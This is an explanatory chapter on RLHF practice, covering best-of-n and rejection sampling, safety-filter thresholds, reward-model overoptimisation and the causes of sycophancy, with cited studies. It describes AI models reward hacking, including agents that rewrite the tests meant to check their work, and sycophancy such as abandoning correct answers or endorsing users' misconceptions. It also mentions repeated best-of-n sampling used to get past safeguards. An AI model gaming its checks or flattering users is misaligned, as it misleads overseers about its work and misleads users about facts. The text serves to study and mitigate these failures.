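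A developer can instead use the computing time to run a larger agent. Nakano and colleagues compared combinations of model size and number of answers at a fixed amount of computing time per answer, and found that drawing several answers, but not very many, was usually efficient. The efficient combinations included best-of-4 for their smallest model and best-of-64 for their largest.

Rejection sampling generates the extra answers only during training. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes other methods that train an agent to reproduce the whole best-of-n distribution with a single answer. Rejection sampling tries more answers per prompt than PPO does, but all from the same version of the agent, so developers have to repeat the process for later answers to build on earlier improvements.

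Training an agent on the highest-scoring of its sampled answers also works only if the answers differ. In Meta's tests, the highest score rose as the number of samples grew, while the median stayed the same. The gap between the two is the potential gain from training on the highest-scoring answer. If the answers are nearly identical, that gap is close to zero and the extra computing time is wasted.

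Developers can filter comparisons as well as answers. In *DEFT*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained on only 5% of the HH-RLHF data. They looked for words that were more frequent in chosen answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and used these to select the examples that should teach the model most about the preferences. A separate reward model scored DPO with their method at 61.6, against 57.7 for ordinary DPO on the full data. Filtering may not explain the whole improvement, because they also added a score based on those words to the training objective. On a version of the data with an extra ChatGPT answer for each prompt, the overall score rose again, but the harmlessness score fell from 74.2 to 71.5.

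### Choosing a threshold

A combined score like Sparrow's can let through an answer with a serious fault. Sparrow's formula multiplied the preference score by the geometric mean of the rule scores. Suppose there are 20 rules, and the reward model gives a 90% probability that an answer breaks one of them and no chance that it breaks the others. The geometric mean is $0.1^{1/20}\approx0.89$, so a probable violation lowers the answer's score by only 11%. If its preference score is high enough, the answer could still outrank seven harmless ones. A separate threshold for each rule would reject it.

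Comparisons only rank answers to the same request, so they aren't enough to set a threshold. The developer can have people label a sample of outputs as good or bad, then count how many good and bad outputs would fall below each possible threshold. Sparrow's rule model learned from labels of this kind, so its scores already estimated how likely a violation was. An ordinary reward model may still be usable, since Meta found that its reward models' scores agreed well with raters' grades on a seven-point scale.

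Suppose 1% of an agent's outputs are bad, and a filter stops 90% of those but also rejects 5% of the good ones. For 10,000 outputs, the results are:

| | Bad | Good | Total | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 | 0.11% |
| Rejected | 90 | 495 | 585 | 15% |

The filter makes bad outputs about nine times less common, but roughly 85% of the outputs it rejects are good. It blocks 5.5 good outputs for each bad one, so it is worth using only if releasing a bad output does more than 5.5 times as much harm as withholding a good one. This is easy to believe for instructions on making a weapon, but harder to believe for clumsy jokes.

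The trade-off gets worse as the agent improves. If only 0.1% of outputs were bad, the same filter would stop 9 bad outputs and about 500 good ones, and fewer than 2% of its rejections would be correct. A developer who keeps an old threshold after retraining the agent may annoy many users for little benefit.

Meta used a safety-score threshold of 0.15 when training Llama 2. On a safety test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers fell below it. Meta used the threshold to choose the reward during training, not to block released answers. When an answer scored below 0.15, the safety score replaced the helpfulness score as the reward. Unsafe answers were probably much more common in the test set than in ordinary use. Where bad outputs are rare, the 89% could fall closer to the 15% in the example.

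Retrying after a rejection can also undermine a filter. If all of the agent's answers to a request are bad, and the filter has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through. The system should therefore limit retries and eventually refuse. Users can create the same problem by repeating a request, and Beirami and colleagues cite research that used best-of-n sampling to get past models' safeguards.

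### Training and screening with the same reward model

The 90% in the example applies to the original agent. If the developer then trains the agent with the same reward model, the filter can stop catching bad outputs. Suppose the reward model gives low scores to 90 of the 100 bad outputs and high scores to the other 10. Successful training stops the agent from producing the 90 low-scoring outputs. The 10 that remain have high scores, so the filter releases all of them.

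The table assumes that the filter always rejects 5% of good outputs.

| Setup | Bad outputs per 10,000 | Stopped by the filter | Share of released outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, filtered | 100 | 90 | 0.11% |
| Trained agent, same reward model as filter | 10 | 0 | 0.11% |
| Trained agent, filter with unrelated errors | 10 | 9 | 0.01% |
| Training makes the high-scoring bad outputs five times as common, same reward model as filter | 50 | 0 | 0.53% |

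In the second row, the filter removes only good outputs, so users would be better off without it. In the last row, training has taught the agent to produce more of the bad outputs that the reward model scores highly. Hardly any output would have a low score, so the filter's reports would look excellent.

Real training is usually less thorough than this, partly because of the KL penalty. The agent still produces some outputs that the reward model scores badly, so filtering them out can help. This would explain why Sparrow benefited from using the same reward models for both training and filtering. But Nakano and colleagues suggest that WebGPT gained little from combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n partly because both methods optimised the same reward model. They also note that reinforcement learning had made the agent's answers less varied, so best-of-n had less to choose from.

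A second reward model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A model trained on the same comparisons may repeat the first one's errors, and so may another AI judge. Using different raters, a narrower question or labels of actual rule violations is more likely to avoid this. Developers should also avoid judging a filter by its own scores. In the 2026 experiment with up to 405 answers per prompt, the standard reward model scored its selected answers higher than the other two models scored theirs, but a separate reference model rated the standard model's selections lowest.

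Having people check a random sample of released outputs is a more direct test. They would have to check many, because at a rate of 0.11%, 1,000 outputs would contain only about one bad output. Checking rejected outputs is much quicker, but it doesn't show which bad outputs the filter lets through.

### When to train and when to filter

The economist Joshua Gans asks in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* whether developers should build preferences into a system during training or apply them afterwards. For a model that estimates whether an output is acceptable, he favours applying them afterwards. The developer trains the model to give accurate probabilities, without treating one type of error as worse than another, and puts the difference in costs into the threshold:

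$$\text{release if } P(\text{acceptable})\ \ge\ \frac{\text{cost of releasing a bad output}}{\text{cost of releasing a bad output}+\text{cost of withholding a good one}}$$

If releasing a bad output is 19 times as bad as withholding a good one, the system should release only outputs that are at least 95% likely to be acceptable. If this ratio changes, the developer can adjust the threshold without changing the model.

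The alternative is to penalise one type of error more heavily in training, which can make the model less informative. Suppose an accurate model sorts outputs into two equal groups, one 30% acceptable and the other 70%. With a threshold of 60%, the system releases the second group. If weighted training makes the model worse at separating outputs, so that the groups are 45% and 55% acceptable, the system releases nothing. Lowering the threshold can't restore the lost information. This result depends on how training responds to the weights, and Gans shows that some common weighting schemes could instead make the model more informative.

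He also argues that RLHF builds one balance of, say, helpfulness, caution and style into the agent itself. With a weak KL penalty, the agent seldom writes answers that don't suit this balance. If the developer later wants a different balance, there will be few suitable answers for a filter to select. Keeping a more varied agent and filtering its answers lets the developer change the balance later.

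Gans also says that building preferences in makes sense when the goal is stable and the reward model is accurate, when there is no time to generate several answers, or when people fail to use good probabilities. He cites a study of radiologists who often overrode an AI's confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements, even though they knew its probabilities were well calibrated. A system that simply recommends an action might help them more.

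The case for filtering is weaker in practice than in theory. The proof about changing goals compares the trained agent with an ideal selector that always finds the best answer the original agent could write, but a real filter chooses from only n sampled answers. If the best answer appears once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-64 finds it about 6% of the time, whereas training could make it the usual answer.

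The ideal selector also knows which answer is best, but a real filter has to rely on a reward model. In Gans's example of RLHF making acceptable answers rarer, the worst of three answers has the highest score but appears only 2% of the time. Best-of-64 would also make acceptable answers rarer in this example. It would sample the bad answer at least once 73% of the time and then always select it, which lowers the average probability of an acceptable answer from 0.74 to 0.54. Gans also acknowledges that the general proof about scoring models doesn't cover an agent that writes whole texts.

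Sparrow's results suggest that developers should often use both training and filtering. Training suits requirements that apply to every user, especially those the agent rarely meets by chance, while filter thresholds are better for requirements that differ between customers or change with the law. For example, a hospital and a homework service could use the same agent with different limits on medical detail. But if training has taught the agent never to mention drug doses, the hospital can't restore them by loosening its filter.

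## How hard to optimise against a reward model

A developer can nearly always get a higher score from a reward model by sampling more answers or training for longer, but at some point the agent's real quality may start to fall while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation, or reward hacking. It happens because selecting for high scores also favours answers that the reward model has mistakenly scored too high.

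Selection can help at first and do harm later. The example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* in which the worst of three answers has the highest score shows both effects:

| | Starting probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Answer B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Answer C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Best-of-n returns C if C appears at least once among the n samples, which has probability $1-0.98^n$. It returns B only if every sample is B, which has probability $0.49^n$, and it returns A otherwise.

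| n | Returns A | Returns B | Returns C | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0.626 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 27% | 0% | 73% | 0.635 | 0.54 |

Going from one sample to four mostly replaces B with A, and average quality peaks at four. By then B is almost gone, so further samples mainly give C more chances to appear. With 19 or more samples, the selected answers are worse on average than unselected ones, even though they score higher.

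### Overoptimisation with human raters

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained several versions of an agent to summarise Reddit posts, using one reward model and KL penalties of different strengths. Raters compared the results with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, raters liked them less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

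OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, gives the example of a 28-year-old who asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. One summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ends in swearing. The best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones, so a much higher score was a reason for suspicion.

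Optimising against a simple formula can work even less well than optimising against a reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, the quality of the summaries peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Human judgements are too expensive for tracing many such curves precisely. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of the raters:

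1. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, scored pairs of answers. The higher-scoring answer in each pair counted as preferred.
2. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.
3. They optimised an agent against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way.

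The gold score typically rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

$a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $a$ measures how much the first steps of optimisation help, and $b$ measures how quickly the benefit wears off. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting level at $d=a/b$. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 answers per prompt. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

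Scores on individual prompts don't change as smoothly as the averages. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had the highest gold score, 0.55. Most people would surely prefer the sponge, so the gold model also makes mistakes.

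#### Data and model size

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and a later, gentler decline. More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, whereas training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

Agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one gained less from optimisation because it started out better. A developer might therefore be able to find the peak with a small agent before training a large one, but this is a guess from only two sizes.

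Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the safe KL limit differs between the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

DPO is also prone to overoptimisation, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and its relatives, known as direct alignment algorithms, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

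Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out the gap between what raters choose and what people want. They also warn that the formulas may no longer hold once agents are capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They thought their GPT-3 models were not capable enough to do this. The warning has become more relevant since then, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

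### How much optimisation the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Under their assumptions, no method can improve average quality by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among possible answers, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

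In this argument, the quality of each answer is a random draw from a bell curve. The best of $m$ draws is at most about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, of which a share $p$ is relevant, and gives no information about any other answer. No training method can be expected to beat the best of those relevant answers. The limit from $K$ has the same form because staying close to its starting point limits how selective an agent can be.

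The lower of the two limits determines the result. If the developer allows little KL divergence, buying more comparisons won't raise that limit, and further optimisation only adds risk when the comparisons set the lower limit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit they set by $\log 2\approx0.69$, and doubling the number of answers in best-of-n raises the KL divergence by about the same amount, so the theory suggests that n can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

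It also implies that the returns shrink quickly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, measuring the peak gold score from best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ alone explained 99.0%, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The pattern held slightly less closely when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

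The results may not apply directly to a developer's budget. Every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts, so more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. The researchers also used no human labels and didn't train an agent. They either picked the best sampled answer or gave higher-scoring answers more weight.

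### Why quality does not always fall

Wang, Tian and colleagues call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", because a single score can't capture everything people care about. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, replies that a single score can still put answers in the right order. Errors matter when they favour bad answers, so scoring every answer 5 points too high, for instance, does no harm.

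Even random errors needn't cause a decline. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average. A higher score still means higher expected quality, however far the developer optimises. Gao and colleagues prove this and conclude that the declines they saw must have another cause. They mainly suspect that optimisation pushes the agent towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, but answers ten times as long may not be.

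In the three-answer example, C lowers average quality because it is both overrated and bad. If its true quality were 0.95 instead of 0.4 and the scores stayed the same, average quality would rise with every extra sample and reach 0.94 at n = 64.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, for best-of-n and some similar methods, under certain mathematical conditions, average quality changes direction at most once as optimisation increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the rise and fall inevitable in their abstract, but their theorem allows all four patterns. A developer can't tell from the scores alone which pattern applies.

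### What a developer sees during training

The usual training charts look healthy during overoptimisation. Lambert's lecture on the subject, the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, describes reward that keeps climbing while evaluations on real tasks peak and then decline. Testing on held-out prompts with the same reward model doesn't reveal the problem, because the score rises there too. With invented numbers, a run might look like this:

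| Checkpoint | KL divergence | Win rate predicted by the reward model | Win rate according to new human comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 71% | 62% |
| 2 | 9 | 79% | 66% |
| 3 | 16 | 86% | 67% |
| 4 | 36 | 94% | 63% |
| 5 | 64 | 97% | 54% |

Both win rates are measured against the starting model. The gap at checkpoint 1 isn't alarming in itself, since raters disagree and random errors inflate the prediction. The clear sign of overoptimisation is that the predicted win rate rises between checkpoints 3 and 4 while the human win rate falls. Wahi uses this combination of a rising score and a falling independent measure of quality as a practical test.

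The score can also rise without any improvement in quality. In one case Wahi describes, a change to an agent's prompt raised its pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new answers copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The agent's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

Reading the outputs often shows what has gone wrong. Lambert's lecture mentions wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repetition of rare words that happen to raise the score. A developer can plot average length and the frequency of stock phrases alongside the reward, but this only reveals shortcuts somebody thought to look for.

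### Stopping early and the KL penalty

The simplest remedy is to save checkpoints during training, collect new human comparisons for each, and release the one people like best. In the invented run, that is checkpoint 3. The comparisons must be new because the reward model has already learned from the old ones.

Finding the exact peak takes many comparisons, because a developer needs over 1,000 per checkpoint to distinguish a 67% win rate from 63% with reasonable confidence. Comparing the two checkpoints directly with each other takes fewer in total. If the developer tests many checkpoints, the one with the highest win rate probably got there partly by luck, so the developer needs to confirm its win rate on another set of comparisons.

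For best-of-n, the developer can choose n in the same way. Khalaf and colleagues can search for the turning point automatically because the curve turns at most once under their conditions. The search uses a sample of answers with both reward model scores and true scores. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) extends this method to combinations of several models and needs only a small calibration sample. Correct answers are enough to provide the true scores for mathematics problems, but people still have to judge samples of stories or advice.

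A stronger KL penalty also limits optimisation. In the three-answer example, the ideal agent under a penalty of $\beta=0.035$ has an average quality of 0.86, slightly above the highest average from best-of-n. Average quality drops to 0.78 with $\beta=0.01$ and to 0.55 with $\beta=0.005$. But the developer needs some measure of true quality to know that 0.035 is a good choice.

In practice, the penalty may achieve no more than stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the starting model, a larger penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. The penalty is still useful, for example to keep a run from drifting too far between human checks, but it doesn't replace those checks.

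### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Early stopping does not fix the reward model's mistakes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists ways to improve the reward model itself, including ensembles and repeated collection of comparisons.

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways to combine their scores. In this invented example, one of three models badly overrates a flawed answer:

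| | Scores from three models | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.0, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.90 | 1.8 | 1.90 |
| Flawed answer | 4.0, 1.0, 1.2 | 2.07 | 1.0 | 1.13 |

When one reward model in an ensemble overrates a flawed answer, the mean score can still favour that answer, so an agent could learn to exploit the faulty model. Using the lowest score instead prevents this as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. Subtracting part of the variance from the mean is less drastic, and penalises answers the models disagree on.

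Running several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tests a design that needs less, in which one network has three output layers. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose and then fell during PPO training. The three-output model did better than the ordinary one and about as well as three separate models, and it needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

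Ensembles are still vulnerable to mistakes that all their members share. The title of a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) reduce the scores of unusual answers without using an ensemble. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. If the prediction is poor for a new answer, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a penalty from its score. They tested this with best-of-n on three sets of reasoning problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512, with the highest percentage at any n in brackets.

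| Selection by | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |

On GSM8K the penalty prevented most of the decline and added almost 10 points at n = 512. On the other two sets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model worked best. The reward model was evidently a poor guide to those problems, and much of the method's benefit may come from avoiding unusual answers.

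That may suit school mathematics better than creative writing, where an excellent answer can be unusual. Yu and colleagues make a similar criticism of methods that keep the whole distribution of selected answers close to the agent's usual output. They argue that these methods treat all unusual answers alike and so reject some that are really better.

### New comparisons on the trained agent's outputs

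Collecting new comparisons corrects the reward model where the agent is exploiting it. In the three-answer example, answer C is so rare at first that only about 40 of 1,000 random pairs would compare it with A or B. Under best-of-16, C makes up 28% of the selected answers, so about 400 of 1,000 pairs drawn from those answers would. If raters see that C is worse, these comparisons will provide plenty of evidence for training the next reward model to rank it lower.

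Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate what such rounds are worth. If the agent covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a newly trained reward model for each, the final gold score increases by

$$b\,d\log k$$

Four rounds therefore add about $1.4\,b\,d$ compared with one, and it takes sixteen rounds in total to add the same amount again. The gain is largest when $b$ is large, that is, when overoptimisation would otherwise set in quickly. More rounds don't help with the random errors that reduce $a$.

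This estimate comes from algebra, not an experiment, and it assumes that each new reward model works as well from its starting point as the first one did and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. The researchers expect the formula to fail when the steps become very small. A developer should therefore check for an improvement after each round, using comparisons that the new reward model hasn't learned from. Further rounds also can't correct a mistake that the raters keep making.

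## When raters prefer the wrong answer

Collecting more comparisons averages out the scattered errors of inconsistent raters, but not a mistake that raters share. Raters may make the same mistake because they like answers that agree with the user, can't check an answer, or don't see everything the agent did.

### Raters who like agreement

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the problem widely known. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five chatbots they tested. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Those chatbots are long out of date, but researchers still disagree about the cause the study proposed.

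The researchers looked for that cause by having GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They used these features to predict which answer raters had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, other things being equal. The effect was small, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer the more truthful answer.

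The reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic trained partly on such data, also favoured some sycophantic answers. The researchers tested it on answers to users who each believed one of 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the user's error usually won, but on the hardest misconceptions they lost 45% of the time. The researchers picked each false answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary false answers would probably win less often.

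Optimising against this reward model didn't consistently increase sycophancy. Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes during reinforcement learning, but best-of-n sampling from a different starting model made this less common. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when training has each effect. Suppose a user states a false belief, and a share $p$ of the starting model's answers agree with it while the rest correct it. Ideal RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its score and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. If the average multiplier is $m_1$ for agreeing answers and $m_0$ for correcting ones, the share that agree after training is

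$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Training therefore increases agreement exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Under a strong KL penalty, this happens when agreeing answers score higher on average.

Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with a false belief and score 1.0 each, while the rest correct it and score 0.5 each. Agreement rises to 41% with $\beta=1$ and to 76% with a weaker penalty of $\beta=0.25$. If only 1% of the answers had agreed at the start, the weaker penalty would raise agreement to 7%, so a model that rarely endorses the false belief is less at risk. Under a weak penalty, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase agreement even if correcting answers score higher on average.

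These scores depend on how strongly raters prefer one answer, as well as how often. Suppose the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of winning in nine pairs out of ten, but only a 1% chance in the tenth because the error is obvious. It wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the Bradley-Terry model uses log-odds, which average $0.9\times0.41-0.1\times4.60\approx-0.09$. Agreeing answers therefore get a slightly lower average score, and training under a strong KL penalty makes them rarer.

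Shapira and colleagues took a set of prompts that each contained a user's mistake, and for each prompt generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The overall effect of preference data on agreement therefore depends on what users ask.

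The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the example with scores of 1.0 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the advantage and keeps agreement at 30%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty prevents any increase in agreement while changing the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. It doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there at the start. It also needs a detector that recognises both false beliefs and agreement with them, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train an agent with the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

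### Whether preference training is to blame

If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic during that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with three families of small open models whose developers had released a version from every training stage. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses on three tests.

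| Test | Model | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
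| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

In every row, the model already had at least 92% of its later score before preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in another four. The average change across all nine was 0.3 points. One of the largest late increases came in Olmo 3's final stage, which used automatically checked rewards rather than preferences and raised the model's agreement with users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

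Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training data activated a pattern inside each model that they had linked to sycophancy. The average supervised example activated it about as strongly as the average preference example, and the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples. This suggests that models learn sycophancy mainly from supervised examples, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers didn't retrain any model without the suspect data.

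The 92% figure understates the effect of preference training, since a model with no sycophancy would still agree with about half of users' opinions. Tülu 3's agreement above that 50% baseline grew by a fifth during preference training, from 34.8 to 42.0 percentage points.

A harder problem is that much of the supervised data came from stronger AI models that developers had already trained on preferences. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, human preferences may therefore have contributed to the sycophancy they found before the preference stage. The study also provides little evidence about human raters, because people didn't label the preference data for Olmo 3 or Tülu 3.

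#### Sycophancy from neutral-looking comparisons

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) got a different result for Olmo 3. They asked 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to each answer. Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

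Yang and colleagues found that preference training increased sycophancy by only 3.3 points on a similar test. But their test used mathematical and medical questions with up to four increasingly forceful objections, and the model already gave way 60.5% of the time before preference training. A developer who used only one of these tests could conclude that preference training hardly affected sycophancy or that it more than doubled it.

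Blank and colleagues then retrained the model on altered data. In about half of Olmo 3's original pairs, a large Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a tiny one the rejected answer. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the tiny model's answers were preferred, produced a rate of 0.6%. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the labels caused the difference.

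Someone reading the pairs would not have predicted this. Only 4% of Olmo 3's preference data contained more than one turn of conversation, and none of it showed a model giving in to a mistaken objection. An AI judge found that when exactly one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy didn't reduce it.

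The researchers' explanation is that training on pairs teaches a model whatever distinguishes the two models that wrote the answers, including habits that no single answer displays. The large Qwen model was 22.5 times as likely as the tiny one to give way under pressure. Across 15 pairs of author models, the logarithm of this ratio explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy. Larger models tended to be both more capable and more sycophantic, so this correlation alone can't show that the author models' sycophancy caused the trained model's. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate the preferred answers, its sycophancy rose less than half as much as with DPO.

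Not all preference data has this effect. Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic during its original preference training, which used an AI judge's comparisons of answers from many models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with answers from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. They recommend generating answers with models that have similar levels of sycophancy, which a developer can measure before generating any pairs.

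#### What human raters reward

Preferring an agreeable answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to grade how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 points for Community Alignment.

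Much, but not all, of this preference concerned valid claims. Where users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The gap therefore seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what the developer asks them, though the datasets also contain different conversations. Even if raters favour agreement only with valid claims, a dataset with few invalid claims could teach a reward model to favour agreement in general.

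Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters who write their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they may believe the mistake in their own prompt. A developer could test this cheaply by having other people judge the same pairs of responses.

#### An experiment that could settle the dispute

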